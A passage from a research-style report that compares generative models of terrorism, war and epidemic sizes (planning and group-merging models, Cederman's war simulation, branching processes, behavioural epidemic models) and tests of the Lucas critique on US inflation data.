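Clauset and colleagues suggest that the two rates may stay close together because states and terrorists adapt to each other, as hosts and parasites do. States would be slightly ahead because they last longer, which would put β a little above 1. This mutual adaptation would also explain why the exponent has stayed fairly stable while both sides changed their methods. But adaptation takes time. Suppose that μ doubles overnight and the police need ten years of steady improvement to double ν. With the event rate held at 14 a year, the expected number of attacks with 12,000 or more deaths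 during those ten years is 0.23, about 26 times the 0.009 expected without the shock, even though the exponent ends the decade where it began.

The model also takes the planners' own choices as fixed, which is the kind of assumption that Lucas objected to. Suppose that planners prefer quick attacks, so that the number of people aiming for a plot of length t falls off as e^(−δt) even without any police. The exponent becomes

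β = (ν + δ) / μ

and δ depends on what the planners expect. With ν = 1, δ = 0.4 and μ = 1, β is again 1.4. Doubling both ν and μ now lowers it to 1.2, which makes the 1,000-fold event four times likelier. Conversely, planners who hear of better surveillance may decide to strike sooner, and this response would raise δ and thin the tail by more than the extra arrests do. Without a model of how δ responds to policing, even the correct formula for β can't be used to forecast the effect of a new policy.

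### Merging and splitting groups

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in 2005, adapting a model of how traders on a stock market form herds. Fighters join together into groups, groups merge, and groups fall apart. Large attacks are rare because large groups are rare. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, extended the model to a whole family and set out its five assumptions:

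1. There is a large, constant pool of N people inclined towards terrorism. New recruits immediately replace anyone who dies, leaves or goes to prison.
2. These people form groups of any size, including groups of one.
3. Any two groups, with k and l members, merge at a rate A₀(kl)^a. The natural choice is a = 1, because k × l is the number of possible relationships between members of the two groups.
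4. A group of size k breaks up at a rate b(k), and always into single individuals.
5. Every group is equally likely to attack, whatever its size, and the number of people it kills is proportional to its size.

Left to run, the system settles into a steady state in which groups of each size form as fast as they disappear. Clauset and Wiegel solved for this state when N is very large. The number of possible mergers then grows as N² but the number of break-ups grows only as N, so break-ups drop out of the balance for groups of any given size. What remains is an equation whose solution involves the square root √(1 − z), and the coefficients in the power series of that function fall off as k^(−3/2). The number of groups with k members is therefore proportional to k^(−a−3/2). By the fifth assumption, attack sizes follow the same law:

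α = a + 3/2

With a = 1, α is 2.5 and β is 1.5. In a pool of 10,000 people, the formulas give 5,000 who act alone, 625 pairs, about 208 groups of three, and only about two groups with 100 or more members. The best estimate of α for fatal attacks from 1968 to 2008 was 2.4 ± 0.2, so the prediction fits well without any parameter adjustment.

The break-up rate b(k) doesn't appear in the formula for α. Clauset and Wiegel conclude that efforts focused mainly on breaking up cells may have no lasting effect on the severity of attacks, unless governments also shrink the pool of recruits by other means. The result applies however the break-up rate depends on group size, but it covers only groups that shatter completely, not those that split in half or lose one member at a time. It also depends partly on the first assumption, which rules out arrests permanently shrinking a movement.

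Clauset and Wiegel think merging is a better target and that obstructing it may strongly reduce severe attacks, but their formula supports this less than one might expect. The overall merger rate A₀ also cancels out, so making all mergers half as common leaves β unchanged, unless mergers become so rare that break-ups dominate and the approximation fails. Obstruction that falls hardest on large groups would lower a, which makes the tail heavier because large groups that merge less readily stay at their current size for longer. With a = 0.8, β is 1.3 and the 1,000-fold event is four times as likely as before.

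The fifth assumption matters even more. Suppose that the toll grows as the size of the group raised to a power γ, so that with γ = 2 a group twice as large kills four times as many people. Group sizes still have an exceedance exponent of 1.5, and a toll of x requires a group of size x^(1/γ), so

β = 1.5 / γ

Setting γ = 2 halves β to 0.75 and makes the 1,000-fold event about 178 times as likely. The tail depends just as much on the assumption about which groups attack. If groups attacked at a rate proportional to their size, β would be 0.5 even with γ = 1.

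Johnson and colleagues went further than Clauset and Wiegel by conjecturing that α = 2.5 is universal for insurgencies and terrorism. In a later overview, Johnson and co-authors defended a unified account of human conflict and also attributed departures from the power law to dynamical processes.

### A simulation of states at war

In both of these models, small groups do the killing. *Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman, 2003) instead simulates states that conquer one another. It was inspired by the physicist Per Bak's model of a sandpile. Grains fall at a steady rate, the slope steepens, and from time to time the sand slides in avalanches whose sizes follow a power law. Physicists call this *self-organised criticality* because the pile reaches the state that produces avalanches without anyone tuning it.

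A late draft of the article, which a blog reposted as *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* (2010), describes the simulation. About 200 states share a grid of 50 by 50 provinces. Each divides its resources among its borders and may attack a neighbour when it has a local advantage of around three to one. Normally a state considers an unprovoked attack in only one period out of a hundred, but if a neighbour is at war, it considers one in every period, because that war creates opportunities and threats. Cederman calls this *contextual activation*. A winning state takes territory and can tax it, but the revenue falls with distance from the capital.

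Technological change corresponds to the falling sand. From period 500 to period 10,500, the distance over which each capital can extract revenue and project force steadily increases. This upsets local balances of power and starts wars, some of which spread. A typical run produced 218 wars and reduced the number of states from 205 to 35 (Cederman 2008).

The sizes of these wars, measured by accumulated battle damage, fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over more than four orders of magnitude. The median slope across 15 runs was −0.55, which gives a β of 0.55, close to Clauset's 0.53 for real interstate wars.

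Cederman then reduced or removed parts of the mechanism. With half as much technological change, β rose to 0.62 and the fit was slightly worse. With none, the power law disappeared: R², which measures linear fit, fell from 0.991 to 0.941, and war sizes spanned only 1.4 orders of magnitude. Without contextual activation, the fit was poorer still. R² is weak evidence here because almost any set of falling points looks fairly straight on logarithmic axes. The much narrower range of war sizes is better evidence that large wars in this simulation need technological change.

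Other settings mattered less. Cederman lowered the advantage states need before they attack, let them move more of their resources between borders, and enlarged the grid, and still got good power laws. But he had to adjust the parameters a good deal to find a world that "simmers" without "boiling over" into permanent war. He reports that extreme values of almost any parameter make the power law vanish. He concedes that the simulation therefore doesn't fully qualify as self-organised criticality.

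The exponent even depends on how the program counts wars. It treats two bouts of fighting as one war if the lull between them is short enough. Lowering the longest allowed lull from 40 periods to 10 raises β from 0.50 to 0.60, which alone halves the chance of a 1,000-fold event.

An earlier version of the simulation shows how β depends on the size of an innovation. In Cederman (2001), *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, new technology spreads from state to state and lowers the superiority that each needs before it attacks. When the technology lowered this threshold by 5 per cent, the slope was −0.75. When it lowered the threshold by 15 per cent, the slope was −0.41, which makes a war 1,000 times the minimum size about ten times likelier. (Cederman measured size there by how many pairs of states fought and for how long, so these exponents are not comparable with exponents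 for deaths.)

In Cederman's simulation, a steady flow of innovations helps produce the curve. If the same is true of real interstate wars, an exponent that stayed the same through the arrival of railways, machine guns and aircraft would be evidence that innovation kept up a similar pace, but not much evidence about what happens if the pace changes. The simulation also gives another reason why a record can look stationary when the world behind it is not. A single straight line fits the wars of a whole run, even though most of the original states have disappeared by the end.

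### What the terrorism data can test

The planning model allows any exponent, while Johnson's conjecture allows only one, so comparing different kinds of attack is a natural way to test them. Clauset and colleagues fitted separate curves by weapon and by whether the attack took place inside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They counted injuries as well as deaths.

| Attacks | Number recorded | Number in the fitted tail | α | β |
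|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 4,603 | 744 | 2.37 ± 0.05 | 1.37 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 412 | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 1.52 |
| Fire | 133 | 85 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chemical or biological agents | 19 | 19 | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 |
| In OECD countries | 1,244 | 158 | 2.02 ± 0.09 | 1.02 |
| In other countries | 9,634 | 438 | 2.51 ± 0.07 | 1.51 |

The exponent for attacks with explosives is almost exactly Johnson's 2.5. The exponent for attacks in OECD countries differs from 2.5 by more than five standard errors, and Clauset and his co-authors reasonably doubt that any single exponent is universal. They favour the planning model partly because its exponent can vary. But the model doesn't predict which weapon should have which exponent, so it would have fitted just as well if the exponents for firearms and fire had been swapped.

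The chemical and biological attacks have by far the heaviest tail, but this estimate is also the weakest. It rests on 19 events, and the database records the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, with 5,012 casualties, a figure that Clauset and colleagues describe as erroneously high. The error has little effect on the exponent because the estimate depends on the logarithm of each toll. Even dropping the Tokyo attack would raise α only from 1.5 to about 1.6. Including the attack has a much larger effect on the average toll, raising it from about 11 casualties to 274.

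Taken at face value, the two fitted curves imply that chemical and biological attacks, though only 0.2 per cent of the record, outnumber equally large explosive attacks above about 7,000 casualties. Nineteen events are too few to establish this, but the curves show how a rare kind of attack could dominate the far tail while having little effect on a curve fitted to all attacks together.

Stability over time is harder to interpret. Clauset and his co-authors fitted a curve to each two-year window and found that α fluctuated around 2 for the first thirty years. After 1998 it rose to about 2.5 and again showed no trend. They attribute the jump to the database, which changed hands in 1998 and began to include many more domestic attacks. If the jump were real, the 1,000-fold event would have become 32 times rarer. Apart from the jump, they found no substantial change in 38.5 years, despite the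 fall of communism, new technology and the demise of many terrorist organisations.

The merging model accounts for this stability more easily, because its exponent doesn't depend on how governments fight terrorism or how many people join. The planning model requires that neither police nor terrorists have gained an advantage over the other in four decades. But the merging model can't explain why rich countries have a different exponent without a further assumption. It can if γ is about 1.5 for attacks in those countries and 1 elsewhere, but then its prediction depends on adjustable parameters.

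Direct evidence about the mechanisms is scarce. Clauset and colleagues call their planning model a toy and support it mainly with examples. Planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 is believed to have started in 1996. Two weeks after the London bombings of 7 July 2005, four men tried to copy them. They had little time to prepare, and none of their main charges exploded.

Clauset and Wiegel write that nobody has systematically tested the merging model's assumptions, and that a direct test of the link between size and severity seems impossible without inside information about terrorist groups. Studies of jihadist networks suggest that cells sometimes combine, perhaps especially for the most severe attacks, although conventional wisdom holds that they avoid each other for security. Nobody knows whether they combine often enough to reach the steady state that the formula requires.

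*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) comes close to testing the link between size and severity, using the attacks of nearly 400 organisations. As organisations grow and gain experience, they attack more often, but their attacks don't become deadlier. Large organisations kill more people only because they carry out more attacks, and a very deadly attack is as likely to come from a small organisation as from a large one. This is a problem for the merging model, because if the death toll really didn't depend on group size, γ would be zero and the merging of groups would produce no heavy tail of deaths.

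The finding is not quite decisive, because a "group" in the model is the set of people who carry out a particular attack. An organisation with thousands of members may send only five, and a group may even include people from several organisations. Still, the merging model depends on severity rising with size at some level, and the best available data show no sign of this at the level researchers can observe.

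The number of attacks a country suffers is also much easier to explain than how deadly they are. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch took a well-regarded statistical model that explains the number of attacks by factors such as democracy, income and past incidents, and applied it to deaths. The largest toll it predicted for any attack was below 10, whereas the largest actual toll was 2,749. Political conditions that change the rate of attacks may therefore have little effect on the exponent, and a forecaster can't assume that a measure which reduces the number of attacks will also make them less deadly.

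### When different mechanisms produce the same tail

The fit to the size distribution can't settle which model of terrorism is right. In the planning model 1/β equals μ/ν, and in the merging model it equals γ/1.5. Whatever exponent the data have, the planning model can match it with some value of μ/ν, and the merging model can match it equally well with

γ = 1.5 × μ/ν

An analyst could estimate β more precisely with data on more attacks, but could identify the mechanism only by observing something else, such as planning times or group sizes. Cederman similarly warned in 2001 that a power law doesn't guarantee that self-organised criticality produced it.

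He has since helped to develop a rival to his own explanation of war sizes. In their 2025 paper on escalation, Clauset and colleagues treat a war as a sequence of years in which the fighting intensifies, subsides or stays the same. They measured these yearly changes in civil wars, because too few interstate wars have yearly data, and used them to simulate interstate wars. When they left out escalation, the simulation failed to produce large wars. When they included it and made the first year 20 times as deadly as in a civil war, the simulated wars came close to the historical sizes, but too few were among the very largest. Allowing two changes a year instead of one gave a close match, as did some other variations.

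The 2025 simulation does not include technology. Its tail depends on how deadly wars are at the start, how long they last, and how much the intensity of fighting varies from year to year. In Cederman's 2003 simulation, stopping technological change removes the large wars. The two accounts may be compatible, since a war can escalate when neighbouring states join in. But only the 2003 simulation makes a definite prediction about what a burst of military innovation would do. To use the 2025 one, a forecaster would still have to measure how the innovation affects those three factors.

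The disagreement is sharper for terrorism because both models cover much the same interventions. The table starts from β = 1.4 for the planning model and 1.5 for the merging model, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Planning model | Merging model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many plots, or twice as many people in the pool | β unchanged; twice as many attacks | β unchanged; twice as many attacks |
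| Every attack kills twice as many people | β unchanged; attacks above a given size 2.6 times as frequent | β unchanged; attacks above a given size 2.8 times as frequent |
| Police break up plots or groups twice as fast | β doubles; 1,000-fold event about 16,000 times less likely | β unchanged |
| Severity rises faster with effort (μ or γ doubles) | β halves; 1,000-fold event 126 times likelier | β halves; 1,000-fold event 178 times likelier |

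A government that relied on the planning model would expect extra policing to make catastrophic attacks almost impossible, while one that relied on the merging model would expect it to have no effect on how severe attacks are. Both governments could cite the same curve as evidence. The two models make the same predictions about recruitment and weapons, so a forecast that depends only on those factors is safer, although both models are untested and could be wrong.

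In these models, two kinds of improvement that people tend to describe in the same way have different effects on the tail. Both are parameter shifts, but only the second changes the exponent. An explosive that doubles the toll of every attack makes large attacks less than three times as frequent. A tool that makes each extra month of planning or each extra member more effective can raise the probability of the largest attacks more than a hundredfold. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out how much a tool helps a small, hurried plot compared with a large, long-planned one.

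## What do generative models of contagion say the tail depends on?

In the models of terrorism, faster planning or more effective groups make the tail heavier, but it remains a power law. Contagion can change more abruptly, because an infection that passes from person to person has a threshold. Which side of the threshold it falls on depends on the *reproduction number* R, the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect:

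R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

Below R = 1 every outbreak eventually dies out by itself. Above R = 1 some outbreaks keep growing until something stops them.

### Outbreaks below the threshold

The simplest model of an outbreak is a *branching process*. One person catches the disease and infects a random number of others, with mean R. Each of them does the same, and so on until nobody infects anyone new. The model ignores immunity, so it suits outbreaks that are small compared with the population. Suppose the number each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when a case has many contacts and a small chance of infecting each one. With R = 0.9, about 41 per cent of cases infect nobody.

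The distribution of outbreak sizes takes only a short argument. In an outbreak of exactly s cases, those s people together infect s − 1 others, since everyone but the first caught the disease from somebody in the outbreak. The number of people that s cases infect is Poisson with mean Rs. A further factor of 1/s removes the sequences in which the chain would have died out before reaching s cases. This gives

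Pr(size = s) = e^(−Rs) × (Rs)^(s−1) / s!

and for large s this is very nearly

Pr(size = s) ≈ s^(−3/2) × e^(−s/s\*) / (R√(2π)), where s\* = 1/(R − 1 − ln R)

The factor s^(−3/2) is a power law with a density exponent α of 1.5, so β is 0.5. The exponential factor cuts the power law off at around s\* cases. At R = 0.9 the cutoff is about 190 cases, and at R = 0.99 it is about 20,000.

So a 10 per cent rise in R, from 0.9 to 0.99, raises the cutoff a hundredfold but doesn't change the exponent. The share of outbreaks that reach ten cases rises only from 19 to 25 per cent, so an analyst with a record of small outbreaks would struggle to tell the two situations apart. But the chance of reaching 1,000 cases rises about 1,700-fold, from about one in 100,000 to one in 60.

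The exponent of 0.5 also applies only to a single disease with a single R. If an analyst pools many diseases whose R values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, β rises to 1. Only diseases with R within roughly √(2/s) of 1 have much chance of producing an outbreak of size s, and the share of diseases in that range shrinks as 1/√s, which adds 0.5 to the exponent. The exponent that Marani and colleagues fitted may likewise depend partly on which diseases were circulating, though their record also includes diseases with R well above 1.

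### Above the threshold

When R is above 1, an outbreak can grow until it begins to run out of people to infect. Suppose that it ends up infecting a fraction z of a *well-mixed* population, meaning one in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. The average person then receives Rz infectious contacts over the whole epidemic, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). The people who receive none are the 1 − z who escape, so

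z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

At R = 1.1 the solution is about 18 per cent of the population, and at R = 2 it is about 80 per cent.

Not every outbreak gets that far, because the first few cases may infect nobody. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that a single first case starts an outbreak that takes off satisfies the same equation, so it also equals z. The table gives the odds when one infected person arrives in a well-mixed population of 10 million.

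| R | Chance of at least 1,000 cases | Chance of at least 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 1 in 60 | practically zero |
| 1.1 | 18 per cent | 18 per cent (about 1.8 million cases) |
| 2 | 80 per cent | 80 per cent (about 8 million cases) |

At R = 1.1 the two chances are the same because outbreaks nearly always either stop within a thousand or so cases or infect close to 1.8 million people. No power law has this shape, so a parameter shift that takes R from 0.99 to 1.1 changes the form of the tail as well as its slope, and adjusting β cannot turn the old curve into the new one.

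The threshold is sharp only in the simple model. Real populations mix unevenly, and R differs between places and seasons, so the threshold would be blurred in a record that covers many countries. Uneven mixing also lowers the final size of an outbreak, as a simulation described below shows.

### How many outbreaks, and how large

A forecast of deaths from large epidemics needs two calculations:

large epidemics a year = introductions a year × chance that an introduction takes off

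deaths in each = population × share infected × fatality

An *introduction* is any event that puts an infected person into the population, such as an infection caught from an animal, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Doubling the number of introductions doubles the number of outbreaks of every size, at least until immunity builds up, and does not change the distribution of sizes. R sets both the chance of takeoff and the share infected.

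Preventing introductions therefore matters more when R is above 1. If R is 0.9, ten introductions a year produce an outbreak of 1,000 cases about once in 10,000 years, so there is little to prevent. If R is 1.1, ten introductions give an 86 per cent chance of at least one large epidemic. Cutting them to five lowers the chance to 62 per cent, but an epidemic that does take off will be just as large. Holding R below 1 prevents such epidemics altogether.

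If people catch more animal viruses because they clear more forest, but the viruses are no more contagious than before, only the event rate rises, as Marani and colleagues' method assumes. A deliberate release of an engineered pathogen would be a new pathway with its own R. Suppose there are ten natural introductions a year with R = 0.9, and someone releases a pathogen with R = 2 once a century on average. Releases would then account for about one in a thousand introductions but practically every epidemic with a million cases. AI tools for biology could in principle affect the number of introductions, R, or both.

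### People respond to infection

R depends partly on how many contacts people choose to have each day. People who hear that a dangerous infection is spreading stay at home, and go out again when it recedes. The discussion so far has left this out, treating R as a property of the disease that changes only when something outside the model changes it. The epidemic modeller Alessandro Vespignani, quoted by Northeastern University (2025), says that forecasting an epidemic differs from forecasting the weather because precautions change how an epidemic spreads, whereas opening umbrellas doesn't affect whether it rains. The plain epidemic model is therefore open to the Lucas critique, even though it is generative. Dangerfield, Fenichel and colleagues add in *Challenges of integrating economics into epidemiological analysis of emerging infectious diseases* that an intervention also changes what people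 expect to happen next, which makes their response harder to predict than if it only limited what they could do.

A dispute in the US Senate during the Covid-19 pandemic turned on exactly this mistake. Senator Rand Paul noted that transmission in New York City had become low, and argued that enough people had already had the virus to produce *herd immunity*, the level of immunity at which infections decline by themselves. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the disease, rejected the idea that 22 per cent could be enough. Ercumen, Guiteras and Spears (2021), in *Biology, behavior and policy*, answered Paul differently, by granting his claim for the sake of argument. The usual formula for the herd-immunity threshold is

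p = 1 − 1/R₀

where R₀, the *basic reproduction number*, is the value of R when nobody is immune. For measles, with an R₀ of about 10, p is 90 per cent. For a disease with an R₀ of 1.2 it is only 17 per cent. So the threshold in New York might really have been low. But if it was, Ercumen and colleagues reply, a likely reason is that restrictions and private caution were holding R₀ down, and Paul was proposing to end the restrictions.

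The inference could go badly wrong. A herd immunity threshold of 22 per cent corresponds to an R₀ of 1.28. If a return to normal life brought R₀ back to 2.5, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. A city that had just reached herd immunity with 22 per cent of people immune would lose it. Each case would then infect 2.5 × 0.78, or 1.95, others, so the number of new infections would almost double with every round of transmission.

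Ercumen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to vaccine trials, which is more surprising because randomised trials are the standard remedy for misleading correlations. Volunteers in the Covid-19 trials did not know whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo, or whether the vaccine worked, so they had good reason to remain careful. People who know they have had an effective vaccine may take more risks and be exposed to more of the virus than the volunteers were. Ercumen and colleagues still consider vaccines overwhelmingly beneficial, but they worry that a trial measures protection at the level of exposure typical of the trial.

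### What ignoring behaviour does to the estimates

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring behavioural change by fitting models with and without it to daily Covid-19 deaths from March to July 2020 in 19 US states and the District of Columbia. One model kept the transmission rate constant. In the other three, the rate fell as daily deaths rose, following a different formula in each. Each of these three fitted better than the constant-rate model in at least 18 of the 20 places.

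The model with constant contacts gave a lower R₀ in every place, by a median of 1.26 compared with the behavioural model that fitted most consistently. Yet it predicted that more people would eventually catch the virus, typically by about three percentage points. Both errors arise because deaths rose steeply and then declined slowly. A behavioural model reproduces this pattern with a highly contagious virus that people then learn to avoid. A model with constant contacts can fit only one moderate transmission rate to the whole period, and its epidemic ends only when too few people are left to infect.

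Nobody observed the true R₀ or final size, so the comparison with real data shows only that the models disagree. Pant and colleagues therefore used a behavioural model to simulate epidemics in which both values were known. The constant model made the same two errors, and they grew as the behavioural response became stronger. The choice of the 20 places may somewhat favour the behavioural models, because the selection rules kept only places with a clear rise and fall in deaths.

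Behaviour also changes how deaths depend on the disease. One of the three formulas divides the transmission rate by 1 + ζ × (deaths per day), where ζ measures how strongly people react. While few people are immune, infections stop growing once this divisor equals R₀, which happens when

deaths per day = (R₀ − 1) / ζ

With R₀ = 3 and ζ = 0.05, the strongest response Pant and colleagues considered, deaths level off at 40 a day. The fatality rate doesn't appear in the formula. A disease that is twice as deadly frightens people at half the number of infections, so half as many catch it each day and the same number die. If a vaccine arrives after a fixed time, both diseases will have killed about the same number of people. If none arrives and people keep responding in the same way, infections continue until the population reaches herd immunity, and the deadlier disease kills roughly twice as many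 people, over a longer period. A model with constant contacts would predict twice the deaths in either case.

### Lockdowns in a simulated city

*Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) simulates an epidemic to show what happens to a government that ignores all this. The simulated city has 26,600 people, 30 of them infected at the start. Every day the people without symptoms move around the city and can infect anyone close by. The young then go to a fixed school or workplace of about 100 people, and everyone ends the day at home with their household. Household sizes and ages match US census data, and the density of each kind of place matches survey data on how many people Europeans meet.

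People stay away from the city when infections rise. The share who still go out is

share going out = (0.001 / I)^0.12

where I is the fraction of the population with a symptomless infection, and everybody goes out if I is below 0.001. At I = 1 per cent, 76 per cent of people still go out. At 10 per cent, 58 per cent do. Some schools and firms send people home according to a similar rule.

In Bisin and Moro's model, without any lockdown, 77 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease, and 32 per cent have it at the peak. Without the behavioural response, the figures rise to 88 and 45 per cent. Geography matters just as much. If anyone in the city can infect anyone else, as in the well-mixed formula, the total reaches 90 per cent even with the behavioural response. When people mostly meet their neighbours, the virus runs out of people to infect in one district while others remain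 untouched.

A lockdown in the simulation closes the city and half of the schools and workplaces once active cases reach a threshold. Locking down at 10 per cent and reopening when cases fall back to 10 per cent halves the peak, to about 16 per cent. Locking down and reopening at 5 per cent is no better, because so few people are immune when the city reopens that the second wave peaks at 15 per cent, higher than the first. Waiting to reopen until cases fall to 2 per cent reduces the highest peak to 10 per cent and the total who catch the disease from 72 to 64 per cent.

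Bisin and Moro then added a policymaker to their model who assumes that behaviour never changes. In the basic version, the policymaker's forecast of the first peak is too high because people start avoiding each other. The second wave then comes earlier and is higher than forecast because people stop avoiding each other.

A more realistic policymaker learns from the error but wrongly assumes that people's new behaviour will last. The policymaker plans to lock down at 3.5 per cent and keep the peak to about 13 per cent, but cases peak at only 8 per cent. The policymaker correctly concludes that people are making fewer contacts, and bases a new reopening rule on that lower contact rate. The city reopens when active cases are down to about 1 per cent. People see that infections are rare and return to normal, and the second wave reaches 14 per cent. Hospitals with room for the target number of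 patients would be partly empty in the first wave and overflow in the second. The forecasters Lucas criticised adjusted their intercepts in much the same way.

The size of the error varies. In the 3.5 per cent case, the second wave exceeds the target by about 9 per cent. When the lockdown starts at 5 per cent, the second wave is close to the target, because the policymaker also overlooks the extra immunity that people acquire when they go out again, and the two mistakes roughly cancel. A forecaster who had seen only this case would have had no reason to doubt the model. In a city of nine neighbourhoods that lock down separately, the overshoot is more than 40 per cent. When neighbourhoods differ in household size, it is either 26 per cent or zero, depending on where the outbreak begins.

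Bisin and Moro wrote the rules of the simulated city themselves, so their results show that ignoring behaviour can lead to errors and suggest how large those errors might be, but they can't establish that the response formula is right. The simulated people react to infections but never anticipate a lockdown or a reopening, so they lack the expectations central to Lucas's argument.

### Do the behavioural parameters drift too?

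Bisin and Moro replace a fixed contact rate with a fixed rule for changing it, but that rule may fail too. They call their formula "reduced-form", and its exponent comes from data on swine flu. People might react more strongly to a deadlier disease, or grow tired of caution in the second year. Economists such as McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, instead treat the spread of a disease as the outcome of people's own choices, but this requires estimating what people want.

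In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) add behaviour to an epidemic model. The share of people who keep their distance grows when distancing has a higher pay-off than not distancing, and the pay-offs depend on how common the infection is. The team estimated four pay-off differences for each of four US states from Covid-19 hospital data. In three of the four states, Texas, California and Arizona, the model's forecast error over the next two to three months was 31 to 56 per cent lower than that of a seasonal model without behaviour.

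The estimated incentives were less stable than the forecasts. When Hong and colleagues used 90 days of Texan data, the estimates implied growing waves. With 120 days, they implied different incentives and shrinking waves, and with 150 days, a third combination. Colorado's estimated incentives stayed the same type throughout, but the behavioural model forecast no better there than the plain one, because the seasons alone accounted for the next wave. The behavioural model also doesn't represent government orders separately, so its estimates mix what people wanted with what the law required. The estimated incentives would probably change if the orders did, so the original Lucas critique applies to this model even though it was built to avoid that problem.

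Hong and colleagues also simulated epidemics with known incentives, added noise, and tried to recover the incentives. In the two scenarios where the epidemic had a single large peak, the fitted curves followed the infections closely, but the estimated incentives were wrong by more than half of their true total size. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, found systematic errors in the behavioural parameters when the data covered only the first wave, even with accurate data and the correct model. People react to risk with a delay that can last about as long as a wave, so the parameters can be measured only after the period when a forecaster would most want them.

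The objection is therefore right about the numbers, but it is a weaker argument for going back to the plain model. Constant contacts are also an assumption about behaviour, namely that ζ is zero, and the evidence against that value is strong. A modeller could instead use measured behaviour, such as phone data on how much people move about. This avoids guessing at a rule, but forecasting still requires an estimate of next month's movements. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared the two approaches in nine regions. Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour* reports that models with a behavioural rule often did as well as those using mobility data, or better.

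Some conclusions also hold when the rule is unknown. Pant and colleagues proved that, for a given R₀, an epidemic in which deaths reduce transmission never infects a larger share of the population than one with constant contacts. This is true whatever the form or strength of the response, so the final-size equation gives an upper limit that holds even if behaviour drifts. At R₀ = 2, the limit is about 80 per cent of a well-mixed population. The proof assumes that fear never raises transmission above its normal level, but people fleeing an infected city might raise it. The limit will also be too low if R₀ is underestimated, which tends to happen when a forecaster estimates it from a past epidemic and ignores behaviour.

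## Have generative models held up better than fitted ones when conditions changed?

Generative models have not reliably held up better than fitted ones when conditions changed. Economists have tested this more directly than researchers on war or disease. In one careful test, models designed to survive a change of policy were less stable than the simple equations they were meant to replace. Together, the cases support the narrower claim that a model is protected only against the changes it represents.

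### Testing the critique on American inflation

Lucas expected a model of people's plans to hold up better under a policy change than an equation fitted to their past behaviour. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) treated this as a prediction that could be false. A fitted equation may survive a policy change because the change was small, or because people forecast by a fixed rule of thumb. A model with explicit expectations may fail because it is wrong about what people want or how they form their expectations.

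They compared small models of the US economy on quarterly data from 1966 to 1997. In the backward-looking model, inflation depends on its own values over the past four quarters and on the previous quarter's *output gap*, the difference between actual and normal output. In the forward-looking models, which other economists had derived from the choices of firms and households that plan ahead, it depends on what people expect:

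inflation now = b₀ + expected inflation next quarter + b₁ × output gap

Each model also has an equation for output. The simplest forward-looking model fitted badly, so Estrella and Fuhrer also tried a version in which random shocks fade gradually instead of vanishing after one quarter.

US monetary policy might have changed at three points. In October 1979, soon after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, it changed how it controlled interest rates. In 1982 it returned to something like the old procedure, and in 1987 Alan Greenspan took over as chairman. An equation for the Federal Reserve's behaviour, fitted to the years before the 1979 change, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards. The table shows the probability of seeing at least as much apparent change in each model's other parameters if they had stayed the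 same. Economists usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that the parameters changed.

| Periods compared | Backward-looking | Forward-looking | Forward-looking, gradual shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1979 change and 1979–1982 | 0.66 | below 0.0001 | 0.049 |
| Before the 1979 change and 1979–1987 | 0.46 | below 0.0001 | 0.044 |
| Before the 1979 change and 1979–1997 | 0.35 | below 0.0001 | 0.0015 |
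| All four periods between the three dates | 0.19 | below 0.0001 | 0.013 |

The backward-looking model passes every test in the table and the forward-looking models fail every one, but this overstates the difference between them. The simplest forward-looking model failed only because average inflation and the average output gap had changed, and it fitted so poorly that no test could have found a change in its slopes. When Estrella and Fuhrer corrected for the small sample, the 0.0015 in the last column rose to 0.11. When they estimated the date of the break from the data, they also found one in the backward-looking model, in 1983, with a probability of about 0.02. The forward-looking models still did much worse on that test.

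The test of the backward-looking model was also easy. Its predictions for 1979–1997, made with coefficients from before the break, had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation. But each prediction was for only one quarter ahead and started from the latest actual figures, and inflation seldom changes much in a quarter. Simulating years under a different policy, the use Lucas objected to, is a harder test.

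Estrella and Fuhrer wanted economists to test every model for stability before using it to choose a policy, rather than give up on modelling expectations. Such testing had been rare. A 1995 survey they cite, by Neil Ericsson and John Irons, found hardly any careful formal tests of whether the critique mattered in practice, nearly twenty years after Lucas published it.

### Stable behaviour and bad forecasts

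The Keynesian economists whose models Lucas had attacked ran some of the early checks. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how Alan Blinder, Olivier Blanchard, and Robert Gordon and Stephen King looked for parameter shifts around policy changes.

Blinder explained inflation by unemployment and past inflation, which stood in for expected inflation. If people had changed how they formed expectations, the coefficients on past inflation should have changed, but he found no significant change between 1955 and 1987. Gordon and King estimated how much output the country loses for each percentage point it cuts from inflation. They found no break in their inflation equation, even though the rule for money growth had changed in 1967. Later estimates of the output lost in Volcker's disinflation were close to estimates from the late 1970s, so the relationship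 between disinflation and lost output held through a policy change that came after economists had measured it.

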